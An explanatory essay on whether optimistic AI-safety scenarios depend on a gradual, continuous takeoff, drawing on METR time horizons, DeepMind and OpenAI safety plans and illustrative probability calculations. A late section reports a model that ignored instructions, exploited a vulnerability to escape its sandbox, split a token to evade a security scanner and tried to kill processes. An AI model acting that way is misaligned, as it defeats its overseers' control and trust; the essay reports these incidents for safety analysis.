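# Does every optimistic AI scenario depend on a gradual takeoff?

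## Takeoff: speed and continuity as separate properties

An artificial intelligence (AI) takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human researchers to far exceeding them. Nobody knows how long it would last, or whether AI would pass through every level of ability. The answers matter for safety because several of the main reasons for expecting advanced AI to go well assume a gradual takeoff, in which people can watch the systems improve and fix what goes wrong. But "gradual" covers two properties, calendar speed and continuity. Calendar speed is how much capability rises per month or year. Continuity means that capability rises without large jumps relative to the computing power, data and research effort that go into it. A takeoff can be continuous without being slow, or the reverse.

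The fault people most hope to fix in that time is misalignment. Alignment means getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind plans to handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that equals skilled people across most mental work. The paper defines a system as misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. One of its examples is a system that gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny, even though the system has information that they are wrong. The paper extends "knowingly" to cover a bias instilled by training, but it excludes accidents, such as a grid controller burning out a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance.

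### Where the idea came from

The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a still better one, which could do the same, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The argument includes no timetable and doesn't cover what happens before the first such machine exists. Most of the later disagreement is about that earlier period.

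Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for an abrupt takeoff in 2008. An AI that rewrites its own code improves the system making the improvements. Yudkowsky argued that the gains would either shrink with each round until progress stopped, or grow with each round so that progress accelerated. He thought the returns were unlikely to fall in the narrow range between, where people could follow the AI's progress. He also drew on evolution. Humans and chimpanzees differ little in biology but enormously in what they can do, which hints at a threshold.

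Yudkowsky expects takeoff to be both fast and discontinuous, but these are separate claims. Self-improvement makes progress fast, but it produces a jump only if the capacity for it appears all at once, so that a system just below the threshold gains almost nothing from working on itself and a system just above it gains a great deal. If AI helps a little with AI research before it helps a lot, progress can be fast without a jump.

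Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) classified takeoffs only by how long they last. In the summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. These categories don't distinguish continuous progress from sudden jumps. An eight-month takeoff also counts as moderate, though eight months is hardly enough time to draft and pass a major law. For safety, it is more useful to call a takeoff fast if it moves too quickly for people to respond unaided, even if it lasts a year.

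### Putting numbers on "gradual"

In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test for slow takeoff that can be checked against economic statistics. As AI Impacts quotes it, a takeoff is slow if a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles comes before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Christiano reasoned that merely very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI and will already speed up growth.

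The test is easier to pass than the word "slow" suggests. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a case in which AI output simply adds to human output and triples every year. Suppose human output is 100. World output first doubles within a year when AI output grows from 100 to 300, taking the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was 100/81, or a little over 1, so the total grew from about 101 to 200 over those four years. Any ordinary growth in human output carries it past double. The takeoff therefore counts as slow, even though the total grows from 400 to 1,000 in the year after the one-year doubling.

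The same arithmetic gives a general cut-off. If AI output multiplies by *g* each year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output equals human output divided by (*g* − 2). The four years before it contain a doubling only if *g* is about 3 or less. Christiano's test therefore limits the growth of AI's economic output to roughly threefold a year. A takeoff fails the test whether AI output jumps overnight or grows smoothly at tenfold a year.

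World output can also lag far behind AI capability, because regulation and habit keep new tools out of use for years. Yudkowsky has objected that growth figures could stay ordinary until a dangerous system acts.

Jumps need their own measure. For past technologies, AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, arrived in a single step. If a vehicle speed record had been rising by 2 km/h a year and one new model beat it by 40 km/h, that would be a twenty-year jump. But this measure also compares progress with calendar time, so a sudden tenfold rise in spending could register as a jump even if each unit of money bought no more progress than before.

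Shah and colleagues rely on "approximate continuity", by which they mean that general capability will not jump while inputs such as computing power and research effort rise relatively gradually. They set aside leaps such as a single step from current chatbots to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete. They state that they assume no limit on the speed of progress in calendar time, so a takeoff that is "slow" in this sense could still happen quickly.

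A line of calculus makes the separation plain. Write *C* for capability, *I* for inputs and *t* for time:

*dC/dt = (dC/dI) × (dI/dt)*

Continuity means that a small addition to the inputs never produces a huge rise in capability. Calendar speed also depends on how quickly the inputs grow, so a continuous takeoff can be arbitrarily fast if they grow fast enough. They might grow that fast because research effort is one of the inputs and AI can supply it. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that automated research will produce more and better AI systems, which then do more research, leaving very little calendar time to notice problems and react.

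The weakness of this definition is that the more inputs one counts, the harder it is for any takeoff to qualify as a jump. A commenter on the essay *Continuity Assumptions* points out that if one plots AI capability against computing power alone, capability will appear to shoot up when a system starts improving its own software, even though computing power stays constant. If one also counts research effort, including the AI's own, the same history may look smooth.

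### The four combinations

| | Slow by the calendar | Fast by the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| **Continuous** | Over thirty years, AI goes from doing a researcher's day of work to running whole laboratories. Each generation costs more than the last and does somewhat more, and firms, courts and regulators live with it for years. | AI does a growing share of the research at one company, and each month's model is somewhat better than the last. A dozen models separate one that matches the staff from one far beyond them. The run takes a year. |
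| **Jumping** | A new training method, on the same chips, yields a system that runs year-long research projects where its predecessor managed an afternoon's task. Nothing in between ever existed. The next advance needs hardware that takes fifteen years to build. | A programmer tries a new algorithm on Friday, on computers the company already owns. By Monday the system outperforms every research group on Earth, and nobody has ever run anything between it and Friday's chatbot. |

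In a slow takeoff with a jump, people have years to think but no intermediate system to study. A continuous but very fast takeoff produces intermediate systems but leaves little time to study them. People most often overlook this second case because "continuous" sounds reassuring.

*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares a fast but continuous takeoff to Mount Everest, where each point on the face is only slightly higher or lower than the point a millimetre away, but the face is still steep. The essay discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson that doesn't require a sudden jump in capabilities. He estimates that it will take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, measured by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI will follow within another year.

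People disagree about whether continuity helps at such speeds. *Continuity Assumptions* argues that a continuous rise in capability, even one so steep that it looks like a jump from a distance, is safer than a true jump because it includes systems "somewhere in between", such as an AI that has begun to deceive but does it badly. One commenter asked what practical difference this would make if AI rose continuously in 24 hours from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond any human's. The reply was that developers control how long training runs and could stop it partway if their monitoring were quick enough. The commenter expected even a rise lasting a year or two to make little difference, because safety problems would have no easy fix and competition would rule out a pause.

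The reply seems right as far as it goes, but in the 24-hour case someone must have built the monitor, and decided to act on its readings, before the climb begins. Another commenter said the real question is whether change comes faster than people can effectively respond. That depends on calendar speed, so knowing that a takeoff is continuous isn't enough to answer it.

Christiano's own views show that the term "slow takeoff" offers little reassurance. He defined the term, yet he now sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone or something will overthrow the government, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The magazine calls this timeline an outlier even among people who fear such outcomes, but the forecast does not require a discontinuous jump in AI capabilities.

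### A yardstick: METR's time horizon

Arguments about calendar speed need some unit of capability. The most widely used is the 50% time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks towards near-certain failure on long ones. In the standard form, with *h* for the horizon and *β* for the steepness of the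 fall, the chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t* is

*P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)*

which equals one half when *t = h*. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Nor does it mean that a model can do everything a person can do in two hours, since the tasks are self-contained, have clear success criteria and come mainly from software work.

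On this scale, the early GPT-4 of 2023 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had one of 320 minutes. METR (2026), in its January revision, put the doubling time at 196 days over the whole series since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. Doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by between three and four in a year, while doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about seventeen.

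The 89-day figure deserves some caution. The same calculation gave 109 days before METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks, and METR printed no confidence interval beside either number. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. Later estimates are closer to four months.

METR warned in May 2026 that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. To estimate a model's ability, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it solves. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, says that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence for an upper bound on its ability. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the resulting estimate at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight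 hours or more, and METR had timed humans on just five of those, relying on estimates for the rest.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on November 20. It added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase per year. These figures are second-hand, but the doubling time is close to the earlier four-month readings.

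Models did much worse when success depended on judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that time horizons of this kind greatly overstate what AI does in ordinary research work. After adjusting OpenAI's internal data, the essay estimates that models reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives a task length 33 times as long. Some of the gap is expected because METR's human times come from people new to the task, who are slower than experts doing familiar work.

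METR plots horizons against the dates on which companies released their models, so the slope of its chart shows the speed of progress in calendar time. The chart cannot by itself show continuity, which would require plotting capability against inputs. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains, and a leap on the chart may reflect only a modest gain in ability.

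## The argument that three routes to safety depend on one condition

People who expect advanced AI to turn out safe tend to give three reasons. The first is that developers will build AI systems, see what goes wrong, fix it and repeat, which is known as iterative alignment. The second is that AI systems will do much of the safety research. The third is that visible, survivable failures will serve as warning signs, so that companies and governments act before a failure that nobody can undo. All three may depend on a gradual takeoff. If so, they would tend to fail together, and would give less protection than three independent reasons, any one of which might be enough if the other two failed.

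The argument has five steps:

1. Iterative alignment, AI help with safety research and warning signs each work only if takeoff is gradual.
2. No other route is likely to be enough without them.
3. So if takeoff is not gradual, AI will probably turn out badly.
4. If takeoff is gradual, at least one of the three will probably work.
5. So whether AI turns out well depends mainly on whether takeoff is gradual, and people who disagree about the danger are mainly disagreeing about that.

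The conclusion depends on step 4, because someone who thinks all three routes would probably fail even over fifty calm years has no reason to treat takeoff as the main question. The last step also includes a claim about what people disagree about. That claim needs separate support, because the outcome could depend on takeoff even if everyone agreed about takeoff and argued about something else.

A further difficulty is that "gradual" covers both continuity and calendar speed. A takeoff can therefore fail to be gradual by leaving developers without intermediate systems or without time. If one route needs only the intermediate systems and another needs only the time, step 1 is false, and one of the routes would remain available in some takeoffs that are not gradual.

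### Who relies on a gradual takeoff

In 2019, researchers at AI Impacts interviewed five people who were relatively optimistic about AI safety: the computer scientist Ernest Davis, the economist Robin Hanson, and the alignment researchers Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave. In *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, Bergal (2020) reported that all five seemed to expect a takeoff without a discontinuity. Her notes cite all of them except Davis in support.

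Shah was optimistic mainly because he thought people would probably fix problems as they came up. He expected AI systems to fail in ways that didn't cause extinction before they failed in ways that did, and he expected developers to learn from the earlier failures. Gleave and Christiano gave similar reasons. Shah called slow takeoff "definitely a crux", meaning that his conclusion depended on it, but he didn't necessarily mean slow in calendar time. He would worry if people had an AI twice as capable as a human for a few months and then somebody suddenly deployed one 10,000 times as capable. He expected capability to increase in smaller steps, from two times human level to three times to four.

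Bergal also reported that Shah gave a 90% chance that AI systems will be safe without additional intervention, largely because he expected AI to develop gradually and researchers to correct what goes wrong. Shah later explained that the figure covers only the risk of AI systems working against humans in pursuit of some other goal. He advised people not to take it too seriously, since on another day he might have said 80% or 95%.

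Shah accepts much of the argument. He grants that several of his reasons for hope become weak if takeoff is discontinuous. These include his expectations that people will see problems in advance, that AI systems will be understandable enough for people to hand safety work to them, and that developers will see little to gain from racing.

Five interviews with optimists can't show that expecting a gradual takeoff makes people optimistic, because there were no pessimists to compare them with. Bergal's impression was that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who are far more worried, expect human-level AI to arrive fast and perhaps discontinuously. She called this part of "a pretty big crux", along with their expectation that developers who run into a problem will hack around it and redeploy the system. That second expectation is about how companies behave, and could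 be right no matter how slow the takeoff is.

OpenAI made the same dependence part of its public strategy in 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*, which contrasts two views of how AGI arrives. In a "discontinuous world", AI goes from solving toy problems to changing the world in a single moment, and developers can only practise for that moment by treating today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to require. In the "continuous world", AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI now holds the continuous view and gives it as the reason for iterative deployment, which means releasing systems as they improve and learning from how people use them.

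MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which gives its author's view and not the institute's, objects that predicting a change doesn't make it manageable. OpenAI expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from the 1500s, and a reliable forecast of such a change doesn't give people more time to deal with it. The author describes OpenAI as predicting that centuries of change will fit into a few years, but OpenAI wrote only that the transformation would begin within a few years. The objection holds either way, because OpenAI's inference requires enough time between one system and the next for people to learn something and use it, and a series of systems can be continuous without leaving that time.

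The MIRI author also accuses OpenAI of incoherence, since forecasters usually call progress "continuous" when it follows the past trend, and a transformation this large would presumably break the trend. This charge is weaker because OpenAI may mean only that many increasingly capable systems will come before and after the first AGI, which is compatible with very fast change.

Another criticism is that the steps between releases may be too large. In *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's releases would always be like that. The steps between products can be large even if capability rises smoothly with inputs. For example, a company that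 uses ten times as much computing power for its next model may release something far more capable.

Nolan writes mainly about Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI. OpenAI had cited its 2019 decision to hold back the language model GPT-2 as an example of the caution appropriate if AI advances discontinuously. Brundage replied that none of that caution depended on thinking of AGI as discontinuous. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and shared lessons at each one, which he considered fully consistent with iterative deployment. If he is right, a company can't decide how cautious to be with its next release just from believing that AI progress is continuous.

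Google DeepMind's plan is more specific, listing approximate continuity as one of its five core assumptions. Its first author is Rohin Shah, from the AI Impacts interviews. Shah and colleagues infer from this assumption that developers can test their safety methods as capability rises and discover which of their beliefs were wrong. They also infer that developers can prepare for the abilities they foresee over the next few increases in scale, without needing methods that would work for an arbitrarily capable system.

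Shah and colleagues' plan can tolerate sudden improvements that are not too large, frequent or general. A model shouldn't go in one step from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably. Surprises should be rare enough that developers can make an emergency effort to handle each one. And a leap should affect a narrow skill, because a system that suddenly excels at one thing will probably still lack other abilities needed to cause severe harm. The less predictable the improvements, the wider the safety margins must be, until protection is too expensive for anyone. So how well the plan works depends on how continuous progress is, whereas in the numbered argument a takeoff is either gradual or not.

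Shah and colleagues set no limit on how fast AI may improve in calendar time, which raises the question of how anyone could test and correct systems that improve by the day. Filan asked Albanie, one of the paper's co-authors, about this in *45 - Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. Albanie answered that developers would track how much research the AI systems can do and reassess the risks at shorter and shorter intervals. Filan then imagined milestones arriving every three days, and later every day and a half, too fast for DeepMind's staff to devise new safeguards. Albanie agreed that AI systems would have to do much of that work when progress is quick. If developers couldn't become confident enough in the arrangement, development would have to stop.

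This answer makes the three routes look less separate. When AI progress is fast, even if it is continuous, iterative alignment continues only if AI help with safety research works or someone is willing and able to call a halt.

The dependence on a gradual takeoff is no longer a secret. Shah volunteered his reliance on continuity in 2019, and both companies put theirs in writing in 2025. Even so, Albanie said that writing the paper made him work through assumptions that had been implicit in the research, and Filan admitted that he had misunderstood the continuity assumption when he first read it. The need for time is harder to see. OpenAI gives no figure for how long people need between one system and the next. DeepMind's plan states openly that progress could be very fast, but readers have to work out for themselves that human trial and error gives way to AI labour or a halt.

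### What a shared condition does to the odds

OpenAI also recommends defence in depth, which means stacking several safeguards so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. The benefit depends on whether they fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the techniques fail only in the same circumstances, the chance is 10%, the same as with one technique.

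The three routes presumably fall between these extremes. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them. Suppose takeoff will be gradual with probability 0.7. Suppose also that each route succeeds with probability 0.6 if takeoff is gradual and 0.05 if it is not, and that one success is enough.

Treating the three routes' failures as independent would overlook their shared condition and give about an 18% chance that all three fail. Each route's average chance of success is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.435, so each fails with probability 0.565, and 0.565³ is about 0.18.

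The failures aren't independent, however. If one route fails, the chance that takeoff is non-gradual rises from 30% to about 50%, which lowers the odds for the other two. The correct method is to calculate the chance of total failure separately for each kind of takeoff and then combine them:

*P(all fail) = 0.7 × 0.4³ + 0.3 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.045 + 0.257 ≈ 0.30*

On these numbers, safety depends mostly on whether takeoff is gradual. The chance that all three routes fail is 30%, and non-gradual takeoffs account for 85% of it. In a gradual takeoff, all three fail only 6.4% of the time because each can succeed when the others fail, so improving one of them helps little. Raising one route's chance of success in a gradual takeoff from 0.6 to 0.7 cuts the chance of total failure by 1.1 percentage points, while raising the chance of a gradual takeoff from 0.7 to 0.8 cuts it by 7.9 points.

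The result changes if the routes are less promising, for example if each has a 0.3 probability of succeeding in a gradual takeoff and everything else stays the same.

| | Each route succeeds 60% of the time in a gradual takeoff | Each route succeeds 30% of the time in a gradual takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all three fail | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that from non-gradual takeoffs | 85% | 52% |
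| Reduction from making a gradual takeoff 0.1 more likely | 7.9 points | 5.1 points |
| Reduction from making one route 0.1 more likely to succeed in a gradual takeoff | 1.1 points | 3.4 points |

Making a gradual takeoff more likely still helps more than improving one route, but its advantage shrinks from about seven to one to about three to two. The two gains are equal when each route has roughly a 23% chance of success in a gradual takeoff. Below that, improving a route helps more, so the argument depends on step 4. The comparison also leaves out difficulty, and making a gradual takeoff ten points more likely could be far harder than making one route ten points more likely to succeed.

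The calculation also assumes that the routes fail independently once the kind of takeoff is settled, which may be too optimistic. Alignment might be so hard that trial and error produces only systems that appear safe. AI researchers might then produce the same false solutions, and people who saw warning signs wouldn't know how to fix the problem. In the extreme case, the three routes in a gradual takeoff either all succeed, with a 60% chance, or all fail. The chance of total failure then rises to 54%, and gradual takeoffs account for slightly more than half of that. Raising the chance of joint success to 70% would cut total failure by 7.0 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for making a gradual takeoff 10 percentage points more likely. The difficulty of alignment would then be at least as important a common cause of failure as the kind of takeoff.

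Dung and Mai conclude from correlated failures that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others, even if it is less reliable. In the illustrative numbers, a fourth route that resembles the original three succeeds 43.5% of the time on average but reduces the chance of total failure by only 4.0 percentage points. A route that succeeds just 30% of the time, whether or not takeoff is gradual, reduces it by 9.1 points. That is more than the gain from raising the probability of a gradual takeoff by 0.1, so the argument depends heavily on step 2, the claim that no other route is likely to be enough.

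Dung and Mai also provide some evidence on how many safety techniques depend on capabilities growing continuously. They checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail, including extreme or discontinuous growth in capability. They rated four of the techniques as vulnerable to that condition, two as safe and one as unclear.

But this condition combines jumps in capability with very high capability, and they explain the two separately. Training on human feedback fails once people can no longer judge the system's answers, however gradually it reached that level. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, has the same weakness. Jumps are the problem for only two of the seven techniques. In one, an AI model learns from another model's feedback. In the other, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger system. In both, the trainer is weaker than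 the system it guides, and a sudden jump could make the gap too wide.

Dung and Mai's reasoning suggests that step 1 is too sweeping, though they call their analysis exploratory and cover training methods rather than whole routes to safety. Some techniques would fail at high capability even if the takeoff were perfectly smooth. Others, such as finding and altering a model's internal representation of a concept like honesty, don't seem to depend on the size of the jumps in capability.

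### Whether estimates of risk follow views on takeoff

If takeoff were the main thing in dispute, people's estimates of the danger should largely follow their views on it, as Shah's do. He put the chance of catastrophe at 70% if takeoff is discontinuous, though with much less confidence than in his other estimates. He put the overall risk at about 10%, which implies he gave a discontinuity at most a one-in-seven chance. Someone who accepted the 70% figure but thought a discontinuity more likely than not would put the overall risk above 35%.

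Evidence from groups is less clear. The most detailed study is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in 2024. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with strong track records. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. Participants estimated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

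The institute asked both groups to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find dangerous abilities in AI systems, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. The concerned group's best questions tended to be about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. Near-term economic effects made little difference, although Christiano's test of a slow takeoff measures economic growth. Takeoff could still be the crux, because a question that resolves by 2030 may come too early to reveal what kind of takeoff is coming.

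Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Yet the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics also tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. They may expect a takeoff lasting centuries, which would explain their low estimates, or they may expect AI to become very capable fairly soon and remain under human control. The institute lists the reason for the long interval as an open question.

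One result counts against the idea that slowness makes AI safe. The institute also asked about a broader set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the human population and very low well-being. The concerned group's median estimate was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%, but the sceptics spread most of their risk over later centuries. Many of them seem to think a slow transition would postpone the danger more than remove it.

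The institute named three sources of disagreement besides how soon AI will far exceed humans: how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The speed of takeoff affects society's response, since people need time to act. It has less effect on what goals AI systems develop.

A newer survey suggests that those goals may be a rival crux. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those invited, and found two clusters of belief. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool, and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that others overstate the risks of catastrophe. People in the other cluster see advanced AI as an agent that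 may resist control, and tend to expect it to develop a drive for self-preservation. Someone who thinks AI will remain a tool has little reason to fear that it will turn on people, however fast it arrives.

Field's survey can't establish that goals matter more than takeoff, because none of the nine statements that participants rated was about takeoff. Shah and colleagues cite several large surveys since 2016 in which most AI researchers saw at least a roughly even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of machines outperforming people at every task. Field cites a survey by AI Impacts in which about 40% of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. Neither result shows whether the researchers who expect the acceleration are also the ones who expect the catastrophe.

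## Correcting AI systems by trial and error

In iterative alignment, developers fix a misbehaving AI system much as engineers fix a faulty machine. They build a system and try it out, in tests or with a small group of users, until it does something they didn't intend. They look for the cause, which could be the training data, what the training rewarded or the software around the model. They change something and retest to check that the fault is gone and that the change hasn't caused a new one. Then they build a more capable system and start again. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, doubts that this will be enough for AI. He grants that it works well in most technical fields, and that humanity would probably survive if it worked for alignment.

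Trial and error can work only if developers complete enough cycles of finding and fixing failures before the first system that could cause irrecoverable harm if misaligned. The failures of weaker systems must also resemble those of stronger ones, or the fixes won't carry over. The kind of takeoff directly affects how many cycles developers can complete, but it only partly affects how similar the failures are, because two systems of nearly equal capability can still fail in different ways.

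### How many cycles fit into a takeoff

A rough count of the available cycles is

*N = D × T / c*

Here *D* is the number of times capability doubles between the first informative failures and the point of no return, *T* is the time each doubling takes, and *c* is the length of one correction cycle. A failure is informative if fixing it teaches developers something about more capable systems.

Suppose, for illustration, that capability doubles four times over that stretch and that each correction cycle takes 60 days. If each doubling takes 120 days, which is close to the recent pace of METR's time horizon, developers have 480 days and can complete eight cycles. If each doubling takes 15 days, they have 60 days and can complete one. If capability jumps across the whole stretch, they complete none, because they never have an intermediate system to correct. If it jumps across three of the four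 doublings and the remaining one takes 120 days, they can complete two.

AI systems may do some of the diagnosing and fixing, which would shorten the cycle. If *c* falls to 7.5 days while *T* falls to 15, developers still get eight cycles. A jump is worse for iterative alignment than speed alone, because a shorter cycle doesn't help when developers have no system to run it on.

*c* may not shrink far, because developers spend part of every cycle waiting for something to go wrong. Wentworth gives the example of leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but slowly damaged people's brains. A laboratory test would have had to be large and run for decades to reveal the harm, and quicker researchers wouldn't have shortened that wait much.

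The formula also assumes a steady pace. If the first doubling took 120 days and each later one took half as long as the one before, the four doublings would take 120 + 60 + 30 + 15 = 225 days, enough for three complete cycles instead of eight. The last doubling would take a quarter of a cycle, so developers would reach the point of no return without having corrected anything in the systems most like the dangerous one.

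Even in a slow takeoff, developers have limited time to correct AI systems. A commenter on Wentworth's essay observed that trial and error will presumably find a solution eventually, if one exists, but not necessarily within *N* attempts. Wentworth agreed. The commenter also argued that slow takeoffs have a unique drawback, because the problem keeps changing as the systems improve.

### A completed cycle at OpenAI

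OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one full cycle of trial and error. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored internal use of a model that was built to work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The model then misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests had not caught.

One failure happened while the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had instructed it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead followed the contest's rules, which required entrants to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Its sandbox, the closed environment it ran in, blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked, but this one spent an hour finding a vulnerability, got out and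 published its result.

Another time, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. A security scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, which works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole token. It stated in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get round the scanner.

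OpenAI paused access and looked for causes. Its controls judged one action at a time, and each step in such a sequence could look acceptable on its own. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to retain its instructions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it until the user has reviewed it.

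For the retest, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model tried to kill every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards, though more serious incidents involving its agents became known the same summer.

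The retest is the weakest part of this account because the replays couldn't recreate the original situations exactly, the model doesn't misbehave the same way every time, and OpenAI gives no counts. OpenAI also doesn't say how long the pause lasted. It announced the mathematical result about two months before it published the account, so the cycle may have taken only weeks, but the model could have been in use well before the announcement.

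These failures also did little harm and were easy to see, because the model explained what it was doing. Even so, OpenAI couldn't fully undo the GitHub post. It closed the submission quickly, but other entrants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

The case also bears on whether weaker systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones. Earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of the sandbox, so testing them longer would not have revealed that a model might keep looking for a way out. OpenAI learned about that behaviour only from the first model persistent enough to show it. Learning this late was acceptable here because the model was well short of the point of no return.

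### Whether fixes carry over to stronger systems

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether a fix found on a small model still works on a larger one. They chose ten known failures, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, AI agents devised ways to retrain a small open model with about 2 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), aiming to improve its scores on three to five safety tests. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

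The top-scoring method for each failure also beat the untreated model on a test the agents had never seen. The researchers then applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvements held. In simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, the treated models did better on almost every failure, at both sizes. But when the agents worked on only one test, the resulting fix did not generalise, so developers who patch one incident at a time may have the same problem.

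The experiment covers only a 4.7-fold increase in model size, a little over two doublings, and capability may not grow in step with size. Chen and colleagues also retrained each larger model with the chosen method, so they showed that the method carries over when developers reapply it. They didn't test whether a fix survives when developers build on the repaired model. And they picked failures that already had public tests, which leaves out any that nobody has thought to test for.

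Some fixes may transfer from small models to larger ones without retraining. *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) describes work on steering vectors, which are sets of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Researchers found the vectors in models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and translated them for much larger ones. Across seven safety-related behaviours, the translated vectors typically came within 5–10% of the success of vectors made for the larger model. The paper argues for a law that would be pointless if such fixes did not transfer, so its presentation of the evidence may be one-sided.

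Other evidence points the opposite way. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared models from thirteen families and found no consistent relationship between size and safety. In most of the open-source families, the larger models tended to be more vulnerable to attack. Models in a family often share much of their training, so this hints that safety training adequate for a small model may leave a larger one more vulnerable, though the comparison didn't test whether a particular fix transfers.

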